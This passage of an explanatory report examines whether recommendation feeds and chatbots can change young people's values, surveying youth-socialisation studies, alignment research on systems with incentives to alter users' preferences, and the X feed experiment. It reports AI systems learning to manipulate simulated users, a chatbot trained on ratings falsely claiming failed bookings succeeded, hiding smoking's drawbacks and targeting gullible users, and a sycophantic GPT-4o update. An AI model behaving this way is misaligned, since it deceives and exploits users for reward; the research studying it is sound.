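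Cantoni and colleagues surveyed 2,000 students at Peking University. Those who had used the new textbooks trusted government officials more, were more sceptical of free markets and had different views on democracy and political participation in China. These changes matched the aims officials had written down before the reform. The evidence of changes in behaviour was mixed. The economist Chris Blattman, quoting these results, said China was only refining what American and European governments had done well for decades or longer.

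This is good evidence that deliberate, sustained teaching can change political attitudes in the teenage years. It is weak evidence of how long the change lasts, because the students were still at university. The study also included no older adults, and a 45-year-old who had to study the same books for an examination might have changed just as much. Students at China's most selective university may also absorb textbooks unusually well.

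### Recessions and unemployment

Economists have looked for evidence that reaches into middle age by studying recessions, which hit some generations at 20 and others at 50. The best-known paper, *Growing Up in a Recession* (Giuliano and Spilimbergo, 2009), should no longer be relied on. It compared Americans who had lived through regional recessions between the ages of 18 and 25 with others who hadn't. It reported that the first group favoured redistribution more, voted further to the left and put success down to luck more than to effort, and that the effect was permanent.

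The Review of Economic Studies published *Growing up in a Recession* in 2014 and retracted it in January 2023. According to *Retraction of: Growing up in a Recession* (2023), the authors and editors could not replicate the findings and thought a coding error was the likely reason. The original code and data no longer existed, and a new analysis of very similar data didn't support the results.

Bietenbeck and Thiemann (2023) tested the same claim in *Revisiting the effect of growing up in a recession*. They found that people who had lived through a recession when young were more favourable to redistribution, both in the surveys that Giuliano and Spilimbergo had used and in a separate international one. Their results for other outcomes were less clear. The narrower claim about support for redistribution therefore has some independent backing, but the broader one about how people explain success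 does not.

Even the narrower claim depends on where a person grew up. Hansen and Stutzer (2021), in *Experiencing Booms and Busts in the Welfare State and Support for Redistribution*, combined surveys from 13 European countries between 2002 and 2018, with nearly 119,000 responses. For each respondent they worked out the average national unemployment rate between the ages of 18 and 25, and the average share of earnings that unemployment benefits replaced in those years. They compared people born in different years in the same country and asked them all whether the government should reduce income differences, on a scale from 1 to 5. If b is the share of earnings replaced, their estimate is

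change in support = (0.893 − 3.602 × b) × change in unemployment

Where there are no unemployment benefits, a 5 percentage point rise in unemployment during a person's youth is associated with 0.045 more support for redistribution. Under a generous system that replaces 48 percent of earnings, the same rise is associated with 0.042 less support. The effect changes sign when benefits replace about a quarter of earnings. Hansen and Stutzer suggest that young people who see high unemployment without a safety net learn how exposed they are, while those who see it alongside generous benefits may conclude that others take advantage of the system.

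These effects are small. A shift of 0.045 on a five-point scale is about the size of the difference between employed and unemployed people in the same data. The direction of the effect is also disputed. Neundorf and Soroka (2017), in *Political Socialization with and without a Welfare State*, likewise found that the effect of a recession in Britain depended on whether a welfare state existed during a person's formative years. But in Hansen and Stutzer's summary of that work, people who grew up before the welfare state became less supportive of redistribution after a recession and those who grew up with it became more supportive, which is the opposite of what Hansen and Stutzer found.

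Nobody can therefore infer a lasting effect from an experience alone. Two boys could watch the same videos about getting rich, and one could come to admire the people in them while the other, whose father had lost money on a similar scheme, came to despise them.

Most of this work concerns policy preferences, which are attitudes, but one study comes closer to values. In *Recession experiences during early adulthood shape prosocial attitudes later in life*, Bietenbeck, Sunde and Thiemann (2025) analysed answers from about 64,000 people in 74 countries to questions about how they treat others. Those who had lived through a recession in early adulthood were less prosocial later. In an earlier version, the researchers reported that recessions at other ages had no such effect and that the effect was mainly among men.

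Any difference between generations could be due to some other event that happened to the same people at the same time. *Unemployment and Redistributive Attitudes during and after the Impressionable Years* avoids much of this problem by comparing people with themselves over time. It uses a Dutch panel that ran from 2008 to 2025 and accounts for each person's own trend before losing a job. Unemployment increased support for redistribution in early adulthood but not later in life. Except in the oldest group, changes in the risk of unemployment didn't explain this difference. The age difference may be why Keskintürk, who averaged over adults of all ages, found that losing a job barely changed people's politics.

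The Dutch result is the most direct evidence here that the same event affects young people more. But a strong reaction at 22 could fade by 35, and losing a first job at 22 is not quite the same event as losing a career at 50. Like nearly all the research on recessions, the Dutch study starts at about age 18, so it leaves out the years when the boy in the example was watching reselling videos.

### How much does each age count?

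Suppose a survey in 2026 finds that 18-year-olds care more about money than 48-year-olds do. They may care more because they are young, or because they grew up with algorithmic feeds. If researchers survey the same people again in 2056, when they are 48, and find that they care less about money than they did at 18, the cause could be ageing, or it could be that people of all ages came to care less over those thirty years.

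More surveys don't solve this, because birth year is always survey year minus age. If you add any number d per calendar year to the effect of the times, then subtract d per year of age from the effect of ageing and d per birth year from the effect of generation, the changes cancel out and the predicted answers stay the same. So "people born later care more about money" fits the data exactly as well as "everyone cares less with age and more with each passing year". Statisticians call this the age-period-cohort problem, where a cohort is the people born in a given year.

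Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2021), in *The Great Society, Reagan's Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting*, worked around the problem by using outside information about what each generation lived through. They began with polls of white Americans from the five presidential elections between 2000 and 2016. Support for Republican candidates varied with year of birth in nearly the same way in all five, with peaks among people born around 1941 and 1968 and a dip among those born around 1952. The pattern by age was not consistent across elections.

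To explain the pattern, they treated each voter's preference as a running tally of political events, using the president's approval rating as the record of those events. A Republican president with 71% approval scores 71 − 50, or +21, for that year. A Democrat with the same approval scores −21. A person's tally at age a is then

tally = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₐxₐ

where x₁ is the score for the year when the person was 1, and w₁ is the weight of events at that age. The researchers knew the scores and estimated the weights from 215,693 survey responses, covering elections from 1960 to 2016.

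The weights were largest between the ages of about 14 and 24, and by 40 a generation's preferred party was, in the paper's words, "essentially locked-in". White voters born in 1952, who grew up under Kennedy and Johnson, were consistently 5 to 10 percentage points more Democratic than those born in 1968, who came of age under Carter, Reagan and the first Bush. The full model, which also accounted for ageing and the circumstances of each election, explained more than 80% of the variation in voting trends.

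Unlike most research on recessions, this estimate covers the mid-teens, but it is still about generations. Apart from broad differences by race and region, the model assigns the same history to everyone born in the same year, whether or not they followed the news, so it can't show that an event changed any particular person. It also assumes that approval ratings capture what mattered. The weights were much weaker among minority voters, perhaps because a president's national popularity is a poor guide to what they experienced. In *A Generational Voting Model for Forecasting the 2020 American Presidential Election*, Auerbach, Ghitza and Gelman (2020) themselves questioned how comparable generations are in a time of extreme polarisation.

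The theory also made a clear prediction about polarisation that failed. American politicians have moved steadily further apart since the 1970s. If the formative years leave a lasting mark, people who grew up during the later, more hostile period should be the most partisan. *Growing Up in a Polarized Party System* (Jocker, van der Brug and Rekker, 2024) tested this with surveys from 1972 to 2021, measuring how closely people's views on the issues matched their party. The match became closer over time within every generation. Baby Boomers were generally the most polarised, and younger generations were less so, even though they had grown up in the more hostile period.

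Here a powerful change in the environment affected people of all ages, and it didn't leave an especially strong mark on the young. If feeds work the same way, the first of the four claims behind lock-in, that young people are more open to lasting change, is wrong. The analysis of party preference supports that claim. One difference is that Ghitza and colleagues measured which side people took, a choice most adults have already made, while Jocker and colleagues measured how consistently people followed their side, which people can keep learning at any age.

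### Why an early influence might last

The most familiar explanation is biological. Grey matter in the cortex increases until about adolescence and then declines sharply as the brain prunes unused connections. If experience affects which connections survive, the same experience could have a more lasting effect at 14 than at 40. Neuroscientists call a stage like this a sensitive period.

The evidence that adolescence is a sensitive period is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. In *Adolescence as a Sensitive Period of Brain Development*, Fuhrmann, Knoll and Blakemore (2015) reviewed research on memory, social stress and drug use, but not values. They found much evidence consistent with the brain being more adaptable in adolescence, but little firm proof of a sensitive period. Proof would require giving children, adolescents and adults the same experience and comparing the results.

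*Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, 2022), which people sometimes cite on this question, followed more than 17,000 British people aged 10 to 21. Heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both at 19. This suggests that social media affects people differently at different ages, and that the pattern differs between boys and girls. But a girl can become less satisfied with her life without changing her values, and a one-year follow-up can't show whether an effect in early adolescence lasts into adulthood.

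A simpler explanation is that young people have less experience to set against anything new. If a person's view of politics were the plain average of every year since the age of 10, each year would count for one sixth after six years, and a single dramatic year would move the average a long way. After 36 years, each year would count for one thirty-sixth, and a new dramatic year would hardly matter. This explains why young people react more strongly, but not why the effect should last, because by then the dramatic year at 15 would also count for only one thirty-sixth. Ghitza and colleagues found that events in youth continue to count for more, so something must keep early experience from being averaged away.

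Identity may be part of the answer. In the psychologist James Marcia's account, young people explore different roles and beliefs and then commit to some of them. Once committed, they have a reason to interpret later events in favour of those commitments. Jocker and colleagues describe a political version, in which new voters lack the party loyalties that stop older people from changing their minds. The idea fits Daniel and colleagues' finding that children with less coherent values change more. But it is hard to test with natural experiments, which record what happened to people and what those people thought decades later, but not whether they were still exploring at the time.

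The remaining mechanism, and the most relevant to feeds, is that an early influence can lead someone to choose friends, courses, jobs and media that keep supplying it. Suppose a boy's new enthusiasm for money fades by 30% a year if nothing supports it, so that 17% remains after five years. If the enthusiasm leads him to join a group of friends who trade, and their company reduces the loss to 5% a year, 77% remains instead. This can happen even if his brain is no more malleable than an adult's.

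A few years of light entertainment got Mediaset's older viewers into the habit of watching it, and they later turned to it for news. People who were 55 or over in 1985 and had good reception were about 17 percentage points more likely to rely on Mediaset for news after 1991. That news favoured Berlusconi, and Durante and colleagues think this later exposure could explain these viewers' votes. Similarly, in a recent experiment on the social network X, described in a later section, users kept following accounts that its algorithm had introduced them to.

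Those viewers were pensioners or close to it, so the mechanism isn't limited to the young. It may still matter more in youth because more choices are open. A man of 55 can change his news channel, but he has probably already chosen his occupation, partner and home town. The boy, at 17, is about to start choosing all three. If he bases those choices partly on what a feed showed him, they could sustain his belief about money long after he deletes the app.

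### Dispositions that appear after leaving home

A rival explanation for adult stability is that people grow into views they were already inclined to hold. Researchers test for inherited influences by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If r is the correlation between twins' answers, a rough estimate of the share of differences between people that is linked to genes is

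2 × (r for identical twins − r for fraternal twins)

With made-up correlations of 0.6 and 0.4, the estimate is 40%. The estimate is too high if parents, friends and teachers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their views.

Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and Environmental Transmission of Political Attitudes Over a Life Time*, applied this approach to political attitudes at different ages. They found no sign of genetic influence in childhood and adolescence, when the family environment and the individual's own experiences accounted for the differences in attitudes. A substantial genetic influence appeared in the early twenties among people who had left their parents' home, and it remained stable through adult life.

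Attitudes in the panel studies may therefore become steadier in the twenties partly because people have escaped the influences of their teens, rather than because those influences fixed them. If so, whatever a family, school or feed encouraged at 14 could weaken once a young person was free to live as he liked. If the boy still admires rich people at 30, that may be because he had a competitive temperament all along.

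Inherited dispositions can't explain the results of the natural experiments, because genes don't determine which side of a ridge a child grows up on or the year in which a province replaces its textbooks. These results are also compatible with those of twin studies, which examine why people in the same population differ, whereas natural experiments test whether an outside influence changed them. A school reform could make every student more trusting of officials while genes still accounted for much of the variation among them.

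Dispositions also affect people partly through the surroundings they choose, including their friends. Television in the 1980s limited this process because Mediaset broadcast the same programmes to every home in range. A personalised feed responds to each viewer's taste within days, so people can find surroundings that suit their temperament much faster. Researchers could separate Mediaset's effect from viewers' tastes because chance determined which homes received the signal, but a personalised feed removes that chance variation.

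## How can a system built to satisfy preferences end up changing them?

A video company's system could make a 14-year-old boy care more about money without anyone at the company wanting it to. The company picks a target, such as minutes watched, and trains the system to do whatever raises it. The system can do that by finding videos that suit the boy better, but because his tastes change partly in response to what he watches, it could also do it by making him easier to please. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people want, have worked out when changing a user's preferences would improve a system's score.

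### A person whose ratings can change

Most training methods assume that a person's preferences hold still. The world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, the state becomes s′, and a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped this assumption. They added a second variable, θ, for everything in a person's mind that affects how he rates things, including his beliefs and moods as well as his preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can alter θ as well as s:

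chance of reaching (s′, θ′) depends on (s, θ, a)

score for the step = R(s, a, s′; θ)

For the boy, s could be the videos he has already seen, a could be the next video, and θ could be the outlook that makes him finish a clip about reselling and skip one about whales. The next video may change that outlook slightly, and he would then judge the video after it by the changed outlook.

Someone then has to decide which of his outlooks should do the scoring. A feed's log records each response as it happens, so the natural total is

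total = R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₁) + …

over H steps, where H is the horizon, the number of steps that training takes into account. Carroll and colleagues call this total the real-time reward. They argue that some recommenders already maximise something very like it, namely those that engineers train by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that raises the total score over a series of actions.

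In their main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him some costs 100 points at the first step. It also turns him into a believer, and every later helping earns 100. With leaving him alone scored at 0, the total after H steps of conspiracy theories is

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

which is 0 after two steps, 100 after three and 800 after ten. At any horizon longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert Bob. Yet the Bob of the first step would want the system never to show him such things, even if he came to believe them.

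If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, −100 may be too low a rating for the first step. At −10,000, converting him would take far longer to produce a net gain. Carroll and colleagues answer this objection by noting that the converted Bob could inflate his ratings too, and the escalation would never end. They also question whether 100 points from Bob before his conversion can be compared with 100 points from Bob after it. The objection is even weaker for a real feed, because a viewer has no way to register dread. If he skips a video, that is logged as one skip, however strongly he felt about it.

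In another example, the system changes a person in a way that he would reject both before and after the change. In his normal state, he gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Once influenced, he gives 25 points for being left alone and 20 for being influenced again, and he goes back to normal as soon as the system stops. Over ten steps, leaving him alone earns 50 points, while influencing him for nine steps and then leaving him alone earns 185. The system therefore earns more by keeping him in a state in which he gives high marks, even though he prefers to be left alone in both states.

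Carroll and colleagues say a system has an influence incentive if every highest-scoring policy makes a person's evaluations develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This includes side effects, so neither the engineers nor the system need to have aimed at the change. The definition is harder to apply to a feed, where doing nothing could mean showing a blank screen, the newest posts first or a random selection, and each would give a different answer.

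An incentive to influence someone doesn't necessarily make the influence bad. Carroll and colleagues describe a fitness app that can nudge a tired woman, Diana, to exercise. She resents the nudge at first but welcomes it once she has more energy. Her ratings have exactly the same structure as Bob's, but most people would feel differently about the two cases. The mathematics can be used to identify a system that gains by changing someone, but not to decide whether it should.

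### Holding on to old preferences

A tempting fix is to let only the original outlook, θ₀, do the scoring at every step:

total = R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₀) + …

A system that maximises this total gets no credit for a convert's enthusiasm, so it would leave the sceptical Bob alone. But if Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to convert him again if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns what a man called Charlie likes to hear at a time when he endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot might keep encouraging them when he would otherwise have begun to question them on his own.

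They also imagine a cooking video game in which a robot helps a human player, and in which doing a task makes the player like it more. At first the player cares only about delivering plates. She wanders across the kitchen and could easily pick up an onion on her way back. If she cooked it, she would start to enjoy cooking onions, and the outcome would score lower by her original preferences. A robot that maximises that score would therefore block her way to the onion. A feed could have a similar effect on a teenager by never showing him the things that might have interested him next.

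Asking people about their preferences again from time to time won't necessarily help, because they may sincerely repeat preferences that the system has kept in place. The boy's chatbot could ask him every six months whether he still wants to work for himself, but he would probably say yes if it had based all its advice on the assumption that he did.

Scoring an AI by a person's original outlook can even lead it to push the person away from that outlook. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant scored by that ambition should urge him into poetry and keep him there, even though he hates it once he is a poet and rates every further step at −10. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which outlook should count, and none avoided both unwanted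 influence and excessive caution.

Reward lock-in ends when the system stops maintaining it, but a locked-in value stays with the person afterwards. The two are related because a system that keeps catering to an old preference also gives it time to become fixed.

### How far ahead the system looks

Converting Bob raises the system's score only from the third step, so a system that optimized over just one or two steps would gain nothing by doing it. Carroll and colleagues proved a theorem about systems that optimize over many steps. It covers a person with two possible outlooks, original and altered, in a setting where nothing happens by chance. A particular action irreversibly changes the original outlook into the altered one. If the system can earn a higher average score per step after the change than the best average it can earn without ever making it, then over enough steps every highest-scoring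 policy makes the change.

The reasoning behind the proof is that the system pays for the change once but benefits from it at every later step. If the change costs C, the gain over H steps is roughly

g × H − C

which is positive once H is greater than C / g. With invented numbers, if changing a viewer's tastes cost a feed 500 minutes of his attention and then earned an extra minute a day, the change would pay for itself after 500 days. The boy used his feed for about 1,460.

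How much the theorem matters for real feeds depends on whether they meet its conditions. Some altered outlook must score better than the user's original one, which depends on people rather than algorithms. The change must also be permanent. A 13-year-old whose interests may well change by 15 doesn't meet that condition, while someone whose tastes are about to settle comes closer. The theorem also gives no figure for how far ahead the system must look, so training may never look that far.

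A short horizon prevents only some kinds of influence. The ranking score described earlier, which counts only responses to the next video, has a horizon of one. Such a system will always choose clickbait if people click on it, because it doesn't count their later disappointment. With a longer horizon, the lost trust would count against clickbait. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason, and that the test succeeded. But a system that can plan far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also be able to build a habit that the viewer can't easily break.

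Sometimes no intermediate horizon is safe. In one case constructed with the model, the reward for influence starts high and then declines. Influence is worthwhile for the system at every horizon from six to 15 steps, but not at five or 16. An engineer who tested the system only at five and 16 steps would find nothing wrong.

### Tampering with simulated voters

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, ran a simulation to test whether a learning algorithm would find such a strategy if nobody pointed it out. They use "user tampering" to mean a recommender's manipulation of people's opinions to get more engagement from them later. They call tampering learnable if the system could increase its reward by changing those opinions. A system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation than it would have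 made after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender sent each of five simulated users 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. The most left-wing user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the rest. Kasirzadeh and Evans added a rule, loosely based on research into political polarisation, that a post from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

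The algorithm learned to exploit the rule. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts, which helped it identify their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, though they seldom clicked on them. By the second half these users were more left-wing than before, and it showed them left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't usefully change the centrist user's opinions, so it kept showing him what he already liked. It followed the same routine with users it hadn't encountered in training.

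Sending people posts they dislike can increase total clicks, as some rough arithmetic shows. If the most left-wing user's tastes stayed the same, 30 left-wing posts would get about 12 clicks from him. If ten right-wing posts were enough to raise his click rate on left-wing posts to the 75% maximum, those ten would get about one click and the 20 left-wing posts after them about 15, for a total of about 16.

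Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising rule themselves, so the simulation is no evidence that real people respond this way. It suggests that an algorithm will exploit such a weakness if people have it, even if its instructions don't mention opinions. They also hand-wrote a crude recommender that chose posts at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had done best. It got about as many clicks as the trained one, so a recommender that doesn't tamper need not lose many. Even so, the trained algorithm learned to tamper every time they repeated the training. They acknowledge that 30 posts from three sources are very different from a real feed, and that they used a simpler algorithm than companies do.

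### Loops that need no planning

A feed can also narrow a person's interests without looking ahead at all. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled a user whose interest in each item, μ, determines how likely he is to click on it:

chance of a click = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ))

Typically, a click slightly raises μ, the user's interest in an item, and a pass lowers it. At μ = 0, the chance of a click is 50%. A few lucky clicks raise μ, which makes further clicks more likely and so tends to raise it again, while a few early passes have the opposite effect. Jiang and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a user's interest in an item they keep seeing indefinitely will move to an extreme of liking or disliking.

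They distinguish an "echo chamber", in which repeated exposure strengthens a person's interest, from a "filter bubble", in which the system shows a narrow choice of content. In their model, the runaway tendency comes from the user, and the system only speeds it up or slows it down. The boy could have narrowed his interests by reading a pile of magazines, for example, but it would have taken longer.

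They then simulated five recommenders, each of which showed a user five items at a time. Four of them quickly narrowed both the selection and the user's strongest interests to the five items that reinforced themselves most. The fifth picked items at random, and even that would eventually have led to extremes. More accurate predictions, which engineers generally aim for, made the process faster. Adding some random variety didn't reliably help, because it could uncover the items a user was most likely to get hooked on. A constant supply of new items and a limit on how often the system showed each one worked in principle.

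Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, objected that real recommenders treat items as related. A boy's response to a clip about trainers affects whether he gets one about watches. They modelled a common type of recommender that describes each viewer and each video with a short list of numbers and predicts a good match when the lists line up. In the model, viewers drift slightly towards the kinds of content they already like. The researchers proved that viewer and system are then in balance only when the system has inferred no tastes at all, and that this balance is unstable, so once the system picks up some preference, that preference grows.

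In the model of Kalimeris and colleagues, each viewer also has a sensitivity, a number between 0 and 1, that limits how far recommendations can shift him. His preferences drift most for things he likes moderately, and the drift fades once his opinion is firm. A viewer who is still making up his mind about money would therefore move more than one who has already decided, whatever their ages.

Kalimeris and colleagues, several of whom worked at Facebook, also ran a large experiment on a real video recommender. Showing people less potentially objectionable content raised their engagement by up to 2%. So the narrowest feed isn't always the most profitable, and a company may have its own reasons to interrupt a feedback loop. Facebook (2021) wrote in a summary of the work that recommenders can amplify preferences "for certain user behaviors". The effect therefore depends heavily on the assumptions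 about users.

Both models leave out boredom. After 300 videos about reselling, many boys would be sick of the subject. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, describes a related gap between simulated viewers and real ones. Automated accounts that blindly follow a site's recommendations end up with increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. Browsing records suggest that real people mostly reach extreme content by other routes, such as links from other websites. The paper's explanation is that most viewers get little out of extreme videos and skip them when something else is on offer, and the system then recommends fewer of them.

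### Where age would come in

In none of these models does the user grow up. The following calculation adds that, with invented numbers that illustrate the logic and don't estimate anything. Let p be the strength of a boy's interest in money, from 0 to 1, and let his feed devote some share of its videos to the subject. Each month his interest moves part of the way towards that share:

change in p = k × (share shown − p)

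Here k stands for his openness to influence. His interest in money starts at 0.50, and for a year 80% of the videos in his feed are about money. In the first month, with k at 0.1, his interest rises by 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.50), or 0.03. The monthly increases shrink as his interest approaches 0.80, and after a year it reaches 0.72. With k at 0.01, it would have reached only 0.53. The share of money videos then returns to 50% for another year.

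| Openness to influence | After a year at 80% | After a further year at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high (k = 0.1 throughout) | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| High, then low (k = 0.1, then 0.01) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Stays low (k = 0.01 throughout) | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The boy keeps most of the change only if he is open in the first year and becomes less open afterward. If he stays as open as he was, the second year undoes most of what the first one did, and if he was never very open, the first year changes him little.

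Even the interest of the boy in the middle row isn't fixed for life. If his openness, k, stays at 0.01 and the feed stays at 50%, his interest drops to about 0.56 after ten years. For it to stay near 0.69 that long, k would have to fall to about 0.001, or he would have to keep encountering the subject elsewhere, such as through friends who trade or a job in sales.

The calculation also assumes that the boy has no inclinations of his own, because his interest moves only towards whatever the feed shows. Kiley and Vaisey found that adults' answers to many survey questions return to a personal baseline. If the boy has such a baseline for money, his interest would drift back to it even at a low k, provided the baseline pulled more strongly than the feed. Under this rule, a feed that always matched his current interest would never change it. The feed has to overshoot his interest to raise it, as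 a ranking system does when it fills the top of the screen with whatever scores highest.

### What deployed systems have done

A proof that a system has an incentive to change users' preferences applies only to the scoring rule and hypothetical user in the model. A deployed system will act on that incentive only if its training finds a way to change preferences and real users respond as the hypothetical one did. Carroll and colleagues say it is still an open question whether real recommenders trained by reinforcement learning have learned to influence users in harmful ways over the long term. Companies seldom let outsiders see what their feeds maximise or over what time horizon, so chatbots currently provide the more direct evidence.

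In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The chatbot had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost every setting. Within a few rounds, it was telling users that failed bookings had gone through and agreeing with extreme political views. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of the simulated users went ahead. This setting came closest to showing a system that gains by changing what people choose. Williams and colleagues call it unrealistic, however, because they had arranged for the users to enjoy the harmful choice and give higher ratings afterwards.

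The researchers also varied how many users would reward bad advice. When only 2% would, the chatbot still learned to recognise them from hints in their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while giving everyone else sensible answers. The hints were rather obvious, because the researchers had asked for descriptions of people who were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Still, harm to one in 50 users would barely change an average over all users. The experiment didn't test whether teenagers reward flattery more than adults do, but if they do, a chatbot could learn to flatter mainly teenagers.

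The usual safeguards worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. These experiments used a small model and simulated users.

Five months later, in April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the standard test results looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

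So real users' ratings can push a deployed chatbot in the same direction that Williams and colleagues found with simulated users. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much the ratings contributed. The episode also fits the short-horizon problem better than the long-horizon one. People gave a thumbs-up to answers they enjoyed at the time, as they might click on clickbait, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had learned to change users so that they would give higher ratings later. There is also no evidence on whether those few days changed what anyone wanted.

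Reward lock-in is easier to look for, because researchers can test whether a chatbot detects that a user's preferences have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) contains six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. When a life event changes a user's preferences, the user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preferences. In one case, a woman who enjoys open-ended philosophical discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to want direct answers. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. The model being tested has to choose the reply that suits her current preferences from five options, one of which suits her old ones.

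The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. These scores make the models look worse than they are, because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five other models had got wrong without seeing the conversations. A more informative result is that every model did worse when the preference had changed, though by only 2.7 percentage points on average. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the outdated one 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. That share was 47.7% in a separate set of questions with shorter histories, where the user had voiced the preference within the previous two weeks.

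Newer models had the same difficulty. On a sample of 200 questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra got 28.5% right and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11, so the models could use the information but often failed to infer it from the event. People can often infer it. On 87% of the questions, at least two of three annotators who read similar material chose the intended new preference.

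To decide how often their simulated users should change, Li and colleagues followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate their preferences before and after something they had planned to do. After 17.5% of these experiences, at least two of the six preferences had moved by three points or more on a seven-point scale. Some of these shifts will be due to careless answers, and most of the preferences concerned everyday matters, such as food or ways of planning, rather than values. But the result suggests that a chatbot with a long memory will often have outdated notes about its users. Teenagers' answers to survey questions are less stable than adults', so notes about them would probably go out of date faster.

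A model that overlooks a change has no incentive to prevent one, and *HorizonBench* doesn't measure whether outdated answers keep anyone from changing. The boy can tell his chatbot that he has lost interest in business. If he only mentions that he has started volunteering at a hospital, it may keep recommending marketing courses. Stored notes could make this worse. Li and colleagues had the two newer models write notes on the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any changed preferences, and then answer from the notes alone. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 27% to 21.5% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 58% to 42%.

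## Do recommendation feeds change opinions and tastes, and do they do so in teenagers?

A large experiment on the social network X showed that a recommendation feed can change adults' political opinions within weeks. The evidence on teenagers is much weaker. Most of it comes from fake accounts, which record what a feed shows but not how viewers respond to it, and from surveys, which make it hard to separate a feed's influence from the tastes a teenager already had.

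### Seven weeks on X

In 2023, X offered its users two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. In the "For you" tab, an algorithm reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user didn't follow. Users could choose either tab, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited American X users through the polling company YouGov and asked which of X's two feeds they already used. They then randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed a second survey.

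This amounted to two experiments. Of those 4,965 people, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed, and about half of them switched the algorithm on. The other 3,759 had started with the algorithm on, and about half of them switched it off.

| Result after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithm | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Republican policy priorities chosen | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
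| Called investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's political views to the right. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. A shift that size would take someone from the middle of the group past about 5% of the others. Switching the algorithm off changed the index by 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each side.

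The opinions that changed were mostly about that summer's news, which people may still have been making up their minds about. Party loyalty, which most 50-year-olds settled long ago, did not change. This fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that lasting change in adults is rare and tends to occur when the thing they are judging has changed. The experiment didn't measure values in Schwartz's sense, so it can't show whether anyone came to care more about security or less about other people.

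Gauthier and colleagues also recorded what the two feeds contained, using a browser extension that some participants installed. Conservative posts made up 15% of the chronological feed and 17% of the algorithmic one, and liberal posts made up 32% and 33%. The feeds differed more in who was posting. News organisations' share was 27% in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share was 22% and 27%. Entertainment's share was also higher in the algorithmic feed, at 52% compared with 42%.

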